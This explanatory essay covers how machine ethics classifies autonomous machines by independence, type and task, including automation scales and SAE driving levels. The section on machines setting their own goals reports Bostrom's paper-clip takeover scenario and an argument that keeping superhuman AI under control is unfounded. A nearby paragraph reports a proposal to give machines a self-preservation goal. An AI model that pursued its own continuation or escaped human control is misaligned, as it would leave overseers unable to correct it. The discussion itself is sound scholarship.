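# How machine ethics classifies autonomous machines by independence, type and task

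## What machine ethics classifies

Machine ethics is the part of ethics that deals with what machines themselves decide and do. Its questions include whether a driverless car should brake hard for a pedestrian if that endangers its passengers, and how long a care robot should wait before it calls a doctor for someone who has stopped moving. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) defined the field's aim as ensuring that machines behave acceptably towards their human users, "and perhaps other machines as well".

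The term "machine ethics" goes back to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop in AI Magazine, according to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. The field developed later, with a symposium in 2005 and a volume of essays in 2011. Robot ethics preceded the field. Oliver Bendel, who trained as a philosopher and teaches information systems in Switzerland, dates robot ethics to the 1990s in *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), written for the magazine *ict*, and calls it the germ cell of machine ethics. Robots were then the most conspicuous autonomous machines. An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions in a task without a person directing each one, which doesn't require free will. Many of the machines the field now covers have no body.

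The ethics of technology, by contrast, concerns how people should build, sell and use machines. Misselhorn (2018), in *Programmierte Moral*, separates an ethics for machines from an ethics for people in their dealings with machines. One of the book's examples, a care system, shows the difference. Machine ethics covers the system's conduct, such as how often and how insistently it should remind someone to eat, drink and take their medicine, and when it should alert the family. Whether a care provider should install the system at all belongs to the ethics of technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that the real risk of such robots may be that fewer human carers remain.

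Somebody has to program those reminders, so work in machine ethics is partly engineering. Bendel (2018), in *KI und Robotik*, calls it a discipline of design as well as of reflection. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists replying to critics, describe the goal as "artificial moral agents", a term they apply even to systems merely designed to avoid unethical consequences. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) defines them more narrowly as AI systems that can make moral decisions without human intervention, or that have moral reasoning capabilities. Under this definition, a program that reasons about moral cases but never acts on them could still qualify.

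Researchers also disagree about the scope of machine ethics. Bendel says that the field covers how military drones behave, and that the conclusion that nobody should use them would lie outside it. Misselhorn defines the field more broadly and includes the question of whether there are decisions that people should never hand to a machine.

### Bendel's list

Bendel (2013) lists agents, robots, unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), self-driving cars and computers for automated trading among the machines that concern machine ethics, and adds chatbots two pages later. The list appears in *Considerations about the relationship between animal and machine ethics*, a short paper published online in December 2013 and in print in *AI & Society* 31 (2016). The paper is mainly about animals, and in it Bendel objects that machine ethicists had looked almost exclusively at how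 machines treat humans. He calls the machines "(partly) autonomous", so the list includes those that operate without a person only for some functions or some of the time.

- Software agents are programs that pursue a goal by acting in a digital environment. Bendel was thinking of tutors in online courses and contact partners in virtual worlds; the "AI agents" of today run on language models. The word carries no claim that the program is a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and, on most accounts, deserve blame or praise.
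- Chatbots hold conversations in ordinary language. In 2013 companies ran them on their websites to answer questions about sofas or job openings, and visitors liked to ask them whether they had a partner.
- Robots are physical machines. They have sensors that register their surroundings and actuators, such as grippers or wheels, that exert force on them. Bendel mostly means service and care robots, which vacuum, mow, fetch medicine or monitor patients.
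- UAVs, or drones, are aircraft that nobody aboard flies, though a person on the ground may steer them. Armed forces use them to scout, to watch, to destroy equipment and to kill people.
- UGVs are the same idea on land. Bendel names them and gives them no discussion of their own.
- Self-driving cars take over some or all of the driving. Bendel could already point to models that parked or braked on their own and to Google's prototype, while traffic made up of such cars was still a vision.
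- Computers for automated trading place buy and sell orders on financial markets according to a program. The common short name is algo trading.

This classification is untidy. A self-driving car is a ground vehicle that nobody aboard drives, so it falls under two of the headings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts autonomous cars and planes as robots, which would put most of the hardware under one heading. The list also mixes kinds of machine, such as robots, with uses, such as "computer for automated trading", though the same computer could run a payroll. Language models have since blurred the distinctions between the software entries as well. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, describes them working both as moral advisers, which is a chatbot's role, and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions.

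Bendel remarks, without elaborating, that the list contains "very different types for very different purposes". That remark and the bracketed "partly" point to the two questions behind the list. The first is how independent the machine is, and the second is what type of machine it is and what it is for.

A machine's independence, type and task can vary separately. Suppose two military drones of the same model are both sent to find and strike a target. An operator on the ground steers one from take-off to landing, while the other flies its own route and picks its own target. They have the same type and task but differ greatly in independence. Bendel expected such differences to arise in practice, since drones at the time usually fired on a human command and some developers were aiming for full autonomy. A trading program that buys and sells all day without anyone approving its orders is fairly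 similar to the second drone in independence, but has almost nothing else in common with it. Knowing that a machine is a drone is therefore not enough to tell who chose the target, and an autonomous machine's mistakes might kill someone or lose a few cents, depending on what it is and what it does.

### Subject and object

The list covers machines that act. Bendel calls the party that acts in a moral relationship the subject of morality and the party it acts on the object. Humans can be either. In his scheme, animals are only objects, because people have duties towards them but expect none in return. Machine ethics applies whenever a machine is the subject.

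Bendel's example for the pairing of machine and human is a chatbot that replies angrily when its user says they intend to kill themselves. One of his students had tried such messages on real chatbots, and Bendel's *ict* article reports that most of them answered with anger or incomprehension or talked in riddles. Only one gave a seemingly suitable reply to the suicide question, but it was the number of a national hotline that was no use to the person the student was pretending to be.

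When a person uses a machine, rather than the machine acting on the person, the machine is a tool. Bendel gives the example of a jogger who uses a small computer to analyse a run. He notes that one could also say the computer analyses the jogger, but he treats the jogger as the subject because the jogger still seems to be in control. The grammar of the sentence therefore doesn't determine who the subject is. The same distinction separates two of his animal cases. In one, a cow suffers because a farmer runs a badly adjusted automated cowshed, which Bendel assigns to technology ethics and animal ethics. In the other, a self-driving car runs over a blind man's guide dog, which he assigns to machine ethics, animal ethics and human ethics. A machine hurts an animal in both cases, but only the second belongs to machine ethics, because nobody was using the car in the way the farmer was using the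 shed. A shed that adjusted itself would presumably belong to machine ethics too.

Bendel's table of general relationships includes the pairing of machine with machine, such as two computers communicating in algorithmic trading, but his table of moral relationships omits it. He knows that people dispute whether a machine could ever be an object of morality, and he builds the second table on the assumption that it can't. If he is right, one trading program cannot wrong another, and any wrong in the exchange must be to the people whose money is at stake. Anderson and Anderson's phrase "perhaps other machines as well" leaves open the possibility that a machine can be wronged.

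Philosophers usually discuss this with the terms moral agent, for whatever has obligations, and moral patient, for whatever moral agents have obligations towards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on the standard view, AI systems and robots are neither, although that view has been challenged. A machine can be a "subject" in Bendel's sense without being a full moral agent. He thinks that machines have duties only "in a certain sense" and that nobody can sue them or hold them liable. He writes that we can shake our heads and tell them that they made a mistake, but that the mistake goes back to a failure of ours.

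### Do machines decide anything?

Some philosophers think that even this limited talk of machines as subjects is a mistake, because the only moral decisions involved are those of the machine's designers and users. Vincent Müller, writing for AI4Europe (2021), illustrates this with a braking rule. Let H be 1 if there is a human on the road, let M be 0 if that human is not moving, and let B be 1 if the brake is on. If H = 1 and M = 0, the rule sets B = 1. A toaster follows a rule of the same form, turning on its coils if someone has pressed the button and the heat sensor is not over its maximum. Nobody thinks the toaster has an obligation to do so, although the braking rule, put into words, sounds like an obligation to spare a life. Müller argues that obligation requires responsibility, which in turn requires that you knew what you were doing and could have done otherwise. The people who make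 machines meet that condition, and an ethics for making and using machines already exists.

Misselhorn replies that designers cannot foresee every move of a complex system. Chess programs play far better than the people who wrote them. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go, trained on human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed only the rules and practice against itself. Programmers provide the decision procedures but cannot predict the decisions, and for Misselhorn this lack of prediction and control is reason enough to call the system an artificial agent. Like Müller, however, she thinks responsibility requires capacities that such machines lack (free will and intentionality, in her account), so the two disagree about whether the machine decides but hardly at all about who is responsible for the result.

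Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want commercial development of artificial moral agents to stop until somebody offers good reasons for it, also discuss AlphaGo, but they conclude that its unpredictability is not a moral problem. Its designers may have no idea what it will do next, but all it can do is place stones on a board. They argue that a machine's complexity is acceptable if its setting is restricted. They also point out that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role in it. Corti, a program that listens in on emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to the operator, who decides what to do. These arguments work for Go and Corti, but they are weaker for the driverless car in the paper's introduction, which has to react when a child runs into the road after a ball, because a company can confine its cars to certain streets but not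 to streets without children.

A newer version of the objection challenges the inference from "unpredictable" to "agent". Language models generate text by computing probabilities for the next word or piece of a word and then, in most set-ups, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this randomness makes an output hard to foresee but doesn't make the model its author, since the model neither endorses the output nor takes it as its own. Responsibility, on this view, stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Misselhorn could accept this as an argument about blame, but it seems incomplete as an argument against her use of "agent", because AlphaGo's moves surprise people through the program's greater skill at Go, which randomness doesn't explain. Keshet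 also grants that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, which is all that much of machine ethics requires.

Müller sounds milder in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says that if "machine ethics" covers any machine with an ethical impact, it is identical to the ethics of design. The argument about moral agents returns only when the term is used in a more demanding sense.

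The disagreement comes partly from the choice of examples. Müller's braking rule has two inputs and therefore four possible situations, and its programmer can go through all four before the car leaves the factory. Nobody can go through every situation in Go, let alone every conversation a language model might have with strangers. A basic vacuum robot is close to the toaster, so the designer objection looks right for it. The objection looks much weaker for machines that keep learning in use. Bendel thought it would be difficult to blame any individual programmer or client for what these machines do, and that making the machine liable was also "a questionable concept".

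## What "autonomous" means when said of a machine

Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in the German handbook entry *Autonomie*, traces the word "autonomous" to the city-states of ancient Greece, which used it to claim the right to govern themselves, free of tyrants at home and of foreign rule. *Auto* means "by oneself" and *nomos* means "law". Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, applied the idea to persons, who are autonomous when they give themselves the law they act on. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, explains this as deciding for oneself on a goal or principle of action, such as devoting one's efforts to knowledge or to justice. Kant's own notion is stricter because it requires a law that every rational being could adopt.

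Engineers mean something much weaker. For them a machine is autonomous if it can work without an operator, and they take for granted that somebody else has fixed its purpose. A self-driving car's purpose is to get from one place to another safely and efficiently. The word "autonomous" only adds that the car can manage this by itself in the situations it meets. (Totschnig calls the philosophical kind "full autonomy", a phrase engineers use for a machine that completes a whole task without help.)

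The engineering sense is also relative. Gottschalk-Mazouz gives it a general form: x is autonomous in respects a under conditions b, where people usually leave b unsaid. For example, a robot mower may be autonomous in steering on a fenced lawn in dry weather, but may not be if the fence is removed.

### Sliding from one sense to the other

Many philosophers think that only a being with the strong kind of autonomy can be responsible for what it does. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a drone is responsible for its actions because it is autonomous and autonomous beings are responsible for theirs. The first premise is true in the engineering sense of "autonomous" and the second in the philosophical sense, but no single sense makes both true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, responsibility implies autonomy, but a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without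 raising any question of its own responsibility.

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon sees this slide in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand", while noting that Sparrow takes no position on whether machines could be fully autonomous. Tollon's counterexample is a drone that flies to a location a person programmed before take-off and carries out the strike by itself. The people there turn out to be civilians. Nobody would blame the drone, because the mistake was human. The example shows that a machine can be autonomous without being responsible, but it's an easy case because the drone didn't choose the location, which was the one thing that went wrong. If it had, it would be much less obvious that the mistake was human.

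No machine gives itself its own law, so no machine has Kant's kind of autonomy, but a machine may still be outside anyone's control. If a car has nobody at the wheel, there may be no person who could stop it in time. People also make the opposite mistake when they reason that some person must be in control because no machine is really autonomous. This mistake is probably the more dangerous of the two, because its conclusion is reassuring.

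The word also implies that whatever it describes is owed respect. Overriding a person's autonomy requires a justification, but pressing the stop button on a mower doesn't override anyone's autonomy. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) warn that people who describe robots in human terms may confuse statements about what is with statements about what ought to be. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, whose work Tollon examines, would still use the word for machines as long as speakers make clear which sense they mean.

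### Automatic, automated, autonomous

An automatic machine, such as a toaster, gives a fixed response or runs through a fixed sequence once something triggers it. "Automated" mostly describes a job that people once did and a machine now does. Tollon gives the example of share trading, where investors used to phone a stockbroker, who found a buyer or seller, and now place orders online for computers to execute. An autonomous machine has to choose between courses of action in situations that nobody specified for it beforehand.

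Totschnig's contrast between factory robots and self-driving cars shows the boundary between automatic and autonomous machines. Assembly-line robots do delicate work reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings. If someone leaves a part ten centimetres out of place, a welding arm without sensors will miss it. Nobody can prepare a public road that carefully, so a self-driving car has to identify what is in front of it and determine how to respond.

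People use "automated" and "autonomous" more loosely than these definitions allow, so a machine's label is poor evidence of what it can do alone. The standard the car industry uses to grade self-driving calls its top level "Full Automation", although most people would say "autonomous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the history of "automated weapons" with a 1983 proposal from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles".

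### Floridi and Sanders's three criteria

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, approached the matter from another side. They wanted to discuss the good and evil that artificial agents do without first settling whether those agents have free will or mental states, and for this they needed a test of what counts as an agent. Their test treats a system as something that is in a certain state and moves to other states by rules. If s is the current state, i is a stimulus from outside and f is the rule, then the next state is f(s, i). The three criteria are:

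- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state, so some i makes a difference to s.
- Autonomy: the system can change state without a stimulus, so s can change when there is no i.
- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes, so f itself can change.

"Autonomy" is very thin here. A wound-up clock has it.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe it by. For example, if the observer describes a thermostat by the room temperature and the heater, the heater comes on because the temperature fell, which is a response to a stimulus. If the observer describes it by only the dial and the heater, the heater comes on although nobody has touched the dial, so at this level the thermostat has changed state by itself.

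Adaptability can disappear in the same way. A thermostat that learns when its owners get up changes its heating rule over the weeks, so it looks adaptable to them. An engineer who can read the learning program may count the heating rule as stored data, which makes it part of s. In that case, f is the program that updates the data, and that program never changes.

Once someone has chosen the features, the verdict follows from them, so it isn't arbitrary. But the choice can be self-serving. A manufacturer could describe its car at the buyer's level when selling it and at the programmer's level when defending a lawsuit. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* separates being a moral agent from being responsible, so passing the test doesn't settle who is to blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply that uses the same method, discusses whether an agent that changes its own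 programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

The criteria may also be too broad. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three, as part of a case against regarding existing AI systems as agents comparable to humans or other organisms. Floridi and Sanders could probably accept that tentacles are agents, since they already allow that an organisation can be a moral agent. But we would then learn less about a machine from its being called an "agent" than the word suggests.

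### Agency, capability and learning

How independently a machine works is separate from how much it can do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" for any impetus to act, so their definition doesn't depend on whether software really intends anything.

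One of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can't browse the web, so its agency is low. But if it runs continuously in the background, doing large volumes of calculations unsupervised, its autonomy is high. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. An agent with low agency can still do serious harm. If a hospital used the calculator agent to work out drug doses, an error that nobody caught could kill someone.

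Capability, meaning how well an agent performs, is also separate from autonomy. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can work alone on a simple, narrow task. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer.

This definition allows the "user" to be another AI agent. A program that requests approval from a second program at every step therefore has low autonomy by this measure, even if no person ever looks at what the two are doing. This matters for ethics because most moral questions depend on whether a person is involved.

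Whether learning is part of autonomy is more disputed. Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, starts from an analysis by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree along several axes. One axis is how far an agent's own experience has shaped its behaviour. Learning matters on this view because two machines that were identical when new can come to respond differently to the same situation.

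Boden's other axes are how far an agent can reflect on and revise its own mechanisms, and how far those mechanisms arose by self-organisation rather than outside design. Wheeler illustrates self-organisation with Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation of flocking. Each virtual bird stays close to its neighbours without crowding them and matches their speed. The flock holds together and gets round obstacles, although no bird leads it and no program contains a plan for it.

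In the engineering sense, learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. The system that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way can run without an operator even if it never learns anything. Dictation software may learn its user's voice but still type only what the user says.

### Four machines

The definitions classify some ordinary machines differently. Another is a classic definition of autonomous robots that Gottschalk-Mazouz quotes from a 1986 textbook by D. J. Todd. It covers free-ranging mobile robots that "are not teleoperated but plan and execute their own actions".

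| Machine | Kant: gives itself its law | Engineering: works without an operator | Todd: roams, plans and acts by itself | Floridi and Sanders: meets all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | Only if it learns, and only at some levels of abstraction |
| Landmine | No | Yes, once someone has laid it | No | No, it is only interactive |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No | Yes | Yes, if it plans its route | Yes, if it learns the rooms |
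| Remotely flown drone | No | No, apart from built-in routines | No | Not usually, as most drones don't change their own rules |

None of the four is autonomous in Kant's sense, so his definition doesn't distinguish between them. The robot vacuum cleaner is the easiest to classify. Its owner switches it on or sets a schedule, and it navigates around the furniture by itself. A cheap model that bounces off the furniture at random plans nothing, so it doesn't meet Todd's definition, even though it runs without an operator.

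The drone shows why Gottschalk-Mazouz's "in respects a" is useful. A pilot on the ground decides where it goes, yet many drones correct for gusts of wind between the pilot's commands, and some fly home by themselves if the radio link fails. Such a drone is autonomous only in keeping its balance and returning home. If it carries a weapon, people will ask whether it is autonomous in choosing a target, but the pilot still makes that choice.

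The landmine is the hardest case. It has one trigger and one response, so it selects nothing, and a definition that requires a machine to select its actions excludes it. Yet it kills whoever steps on it, soldier or child, without anyone deciding on that death at the time. Some mines have a timer that destroys them after a set period. The timer makes such a mine safer than an ordinary one. It also lets the mine change state without a stimulus, so the mine meets Floridi and Sanders's autonomy criterion, which an ordinary mine fails.

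It still seems right to leave ordinary mines out of machine ethics. A mine cannot treat a child differently from a soldier, so the moral questions about mines concern the people who make and lay them. Once a weapon can tell a child from a soldier and hold its fire, we can also ask how the weapon should behave.

### The objection that people set the goals

Some people would say that even the vacuum cleaner isn't autonomous, because an autonomous thing acts on its own goals and a machine's goals come from the people who design and use it. Johnson, as Tollon presents her view, holds that what a machine does is always tied to those people's intentions. She and Keith Miller compare a traffic light with a police officer directing traffic. Both perform the same function, but we don't judge them morally in the same way.

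Tollon adds a more practical point from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. Developers prepare a system, run it, find an error, fix it and run it again. The system's intelligence is the product of both the preparation and the running, and people are heavily involved in the preparation. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" is the wrong word for AI systems at the level of their design.

People can set a machine's goal and still leave it much to decide, just as a passenger chooses the destination but leaves the driving to the taxi driver. Totschnig describes the purpose of an autonomous weapon as neutralising all and only the enemy combatants in a chosen area. People have set that goal completely, but the weapon still has to classify a man with a shovel, who may be burying a bomb or digging a ditch. If it wrongly classifies him as a combatant, he dies without anyone having considered his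 case.

Alterman makes a good point about credit, but it doesn't show that anyone is steering the car between repairs, which is the period that matters for a pedestrian in front of it.

Wheeler's account of control, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, also counts against the objection. You can control what you do without controlling everything that affects you. A good footballer can't control the wind, but can allow for it and still score from a free kick. So outside influence on a machine's goals doesn't by itself show that the machine lacks control over how it pursues them.

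The objection still has some force when it comes to blame, because someone who gives a machine a wicked goal can't use the machine's independence as an excuse. But machine ethics also includes the question of what a machine should do when its instructions don't cover the situation, and that question arises even if the machine is independent only in how it carries out its task.

### Could a machine set its own goals?

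According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought that a rational machine would never change its final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. In this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Giving up that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will always judge such a change to be a mistake. Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is a superintelligent machine that has the goal of making paper clips and keeps making them until it has turned the whole universe into them.

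Totschnig thinks the argument fails because an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, first of all for their meaning. If the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used paper clips, it is unclear whether the objects it makes are still paper clips. Precise technical terms don't remove the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone who received an order today about "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what the order could now mean.

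Totschnig's other argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and it would adopt the goals that seemed valid to it. He concludes that both the fear of a paper-clip machine and the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under our control are unfounded.

The argument from meaning is convincing but limited, because a machine that reinterprets "paper clip" is still interpreting a goal it was given, much as a judge interprets a statute that legislators wrote. The argument from validity would establish more, but Totschnig calls it incontrovertible, which seems too strong. Defenders of the finality argument can reply that a machine might understand that people expect goals to rest on values without being motivated by that understanding.

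Totschnig also argued in 2020 that the systems of the day didn't test his view, because a self-driving car can learn only about traffic. Language models have since acquired far broader knowledge, so that explanation no longer covers all the machines in use. But broad knowledge isn't evidence that a system chooses its own final goals. Wheeler adds a requirement beyond Boden's axes, that a fully autonomous agent arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience.

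*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* asks whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and suggests instead that it should have an overarching goal of preserving itself. Living things survive by homeostasis, which means keeping conditions such as temperature within the limits that life requires. A machine that had to do the same would have something at stake in its own actions. An engineer would still have given it that goal, so the earlier objection that people set the machine's goals applies here too. But evolution gave us the same goal, and we don't usually conclude that our wish to stay alive belongs to someone else.

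## Partial and full autonomy

In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel classifies a car with cruise control, emergency brakes or parking assistance as semi-autonomous because it works temporarily and partly independently of its driver. A self-driving car is autonomous because it moves and makes decisions independently of people for longer periods. People give it its initial rules, but Bendel says such systems can learn from what they observe and adjust those rules.

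The distinction between partial and full autonomy combines how long a machine works alone, how much of the job it does and whether it makes decisions, and these don't always go together. Cruise control can hold a car's speed for four hours, but it does nothing else. A car that parks itself after its owner gets out does all the driving, but only for three minutes. An emergency brake acts for only a second or two, but in that time it decides, without human input, whether the car brakes for a person in the road. It is hard to say which of these is the most autonomous, and two categories don't help much, so researchers and standards bodies have proposed finer scales.

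### Ten levels, from the seabed

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate in the 1970s. Remotely controlled vehicles could do some of their work, but the vehicles were clumsy, and no computer of the time could run one by itself. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how an operator and a computer might divide the work.

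Their laboratory at MIT was developing a remotely controlled arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the arm to the nut and pressed a button. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set amount, meaning the nut was still on the bolt, the arm let go, turned back and tried again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and the computer returned control to the operator, who could also take over earlier by pulling on the control stick.

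The MIT researchers distinguished between trading control, as in this example, and sharing it. People trade control when they hand a task over completely to the computer for a while. They share it when both work on the task at the same time, as when a car keeps its speed while the driver steers. Bendel's "temporarily" fits trading, and his "in part" fits sharing.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the wording that most people now use, which is roughly this:

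1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
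9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important morally, because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator has fallen asleep, a level 5 machine waits, but a level 6 machine goes ahead.

At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts without permission, and only its reporting changes. A pump controller that logs every action where staff will see it is as independent as one that hides its log, although a hidden log makes mistakes harder to find. The scale therefore measures openness as well as independence. MITRE summarises a five-level scale, published by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, that leaves out reporting. It runs from no automation through advice, approval and veto to full automation.

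### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues thought that one number for a whole system was too coarse. They divided what a system does into four functions:

- acquiring information, such as pointing a sensor or collecting prices
- analysing it, which includes predicting what will happen next
- deciding, meaning the selection of an action
- carrying out the action.

Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high. The ten levels mainly describe decision-making. The paper recommends choosing levels carefully because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, someone who used to analyse data and now checks a computer's analysis has a different job, and may do it less well.

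Three "partly autonomous" machines show why the functions matter. The first is a car that holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead on a motorway while the driver watches the road. The second is a trading program that searches the markets, proposes a trade and places the order if a trader approves. The third is a military drone that flies itself between points a pilot has set and films the ground, while people study the video and choose any target. The ratings below are rough judgements, and other people might set some slightly higher or lower.

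| Function | Lane-keeping car | Trading program | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Medium: it senses lane markings and the vehicle ahead, and the driver looks out for everything else | High: it reads more prices than any trader could | Medium: it films what people point the camera at |
| Analysing information | Medium: it works out its position and distance, but the driver has to judge unusual objects | High: it predicts which trades will pay | Low: people work out what the video shows |
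| Deciding | High for steering and speed, about level 7: it doesn't ask first, and the driver notices what it does | Medium, level 5: it needs approval | Low for targets, level 1: people choose them |
| Acting | High: it turns the wheel and brakes | High: it places the order | High for flying, low for firing |

The same label covers different divisions of work between human and machine. The car acts first and the driver corrects it, so the main danger is that the driver stops paying attention. The trader has to approve each order, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the trader relies on an analysis that nobody could repeat in the time available. If the drone's crew kill the wrong person, a human made the mistake in identifying that person.

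Suppose the air force adds software that marks people in the video as armed or unarmed. The drone's level for analysis rises from low to high, but its level for deciding stays the same because people still choose the target. The label "partly autonomous" still fits, even though a person may now die because the software mistook a tripod for a rifle. The best reason for using a profile is that it shows this change, which a single label would hide.

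Profiles have problems too, because they depend on how broadly we define the task. A car scores high on all four functions if its task is only to stay in its lane, but much lower if it has to get someone to work. The functions are also hard to separate in a car whose neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because no separate stage of the program does the analysing.

### SAE's six levels of driving automation

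The car industry uses a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines levels from 0 to 5 based on three ideas.

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to what is on it. It doesn't include choosing the destination. The fallback, needed when the system fails or can't continue, is for somebody to take over or for the car to bring itself to a safe stop. The operational design domain is the conditions in which the makers intend a feature to work, for example motorways in daylight below a certain speed.

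| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
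| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is the hardest to grasp. If a sensor fails while a Level 3 car is driving itself in a traffic jam, the car signals the person behind the wheel to take over, so that person may look away from the road but can't go to sleep. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself, so everyone in it can sleep. SAE's 2021 revision clarified this distinction and added terms for helping a car remotely, as Brooke and Visnic report in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, an interview with the chair of the committee responsible.

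The levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car. One car might be at Level 1 on a country road, Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park on the same trip. The levels also describe what people are supposed to do, which may differ from what people actually do. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

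The levels in J3016 cover only systems that do some of the driving on a sustained basis, so they exclude emergency brakes and lane assistance that just nudges a drifting car back. The lane-keeping car in the earlier table is at Level 2 because it steers all the time, but a car that brakes by itself for a child can be at Level 0. SAE sensibly excludes momentary interventions because they don't change the driver's job. But the machine's behaviour matters most to the child when the car brakes, and Bendel lists emergency brakes among the features that can make a car semi-autonomous. A car's SAE level is therefore poor evidence of whether it makes decisions that matter morally.

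The latest edition, from April 2021, is technically equivalent to a document that SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists that version as due for revision. The ISO version deprecates the term "autonomous", along with "self-driving" and "unmanned".

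### How hard the job is

The driving levels are for one kind of task. In the 2000s a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a framework for unmanned vehicles of every kind, which it called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. The second edition of its terminology came out in 2008. ALFUS rates a machine on three axes:

- how complex its mission is
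- how difficult its environment is
- how independent it is of people.

The classification includes the first two axes because independence is easy to achieve when a task is simple. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone and one that crosses a collapsed building alone both work without human help, but the second has a much harder task. Calling both "fully autonomous" would do little to help an engineer choose one for a rescue.

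ALFUS also has a summary scale from 0 to 10, which brings back the problem of using a single number. Suppose we rate two robots from 0 to 10 on mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human independence, and take the average. A pool cleaner scores 2, 1 and 9, and a bomb disposal robot scores 4, 4 and 4, so both average 4. The average doesn't show that the pool cleaner rarely needs an operator while the bomb disposal robot needs one for much of its work. Different weights would separate these two robots but give some other pair the same score. For moral questions it seems better to keep the three scores separate, since independence affects whether anyone could step in and the environment affects who might get hurt.

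### Fully autonomous at what?

Even at SAE's Level 5, a car only has to handle the roads and weather that a typical skilled driver could manage, so it may stop at a flooded road or in a blizzard. No system had reached this level by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

A Level 4 taxi is fully autonomous only on the streets and in the weather its makers designed it for, just as the robot mower is fully autonomous only inside its fence. A manufacturer who doesn't state the task can make a claim of full autonomy true by choosing a small enough one, since even a toaster is fully autonomous if the task is toasting bread.

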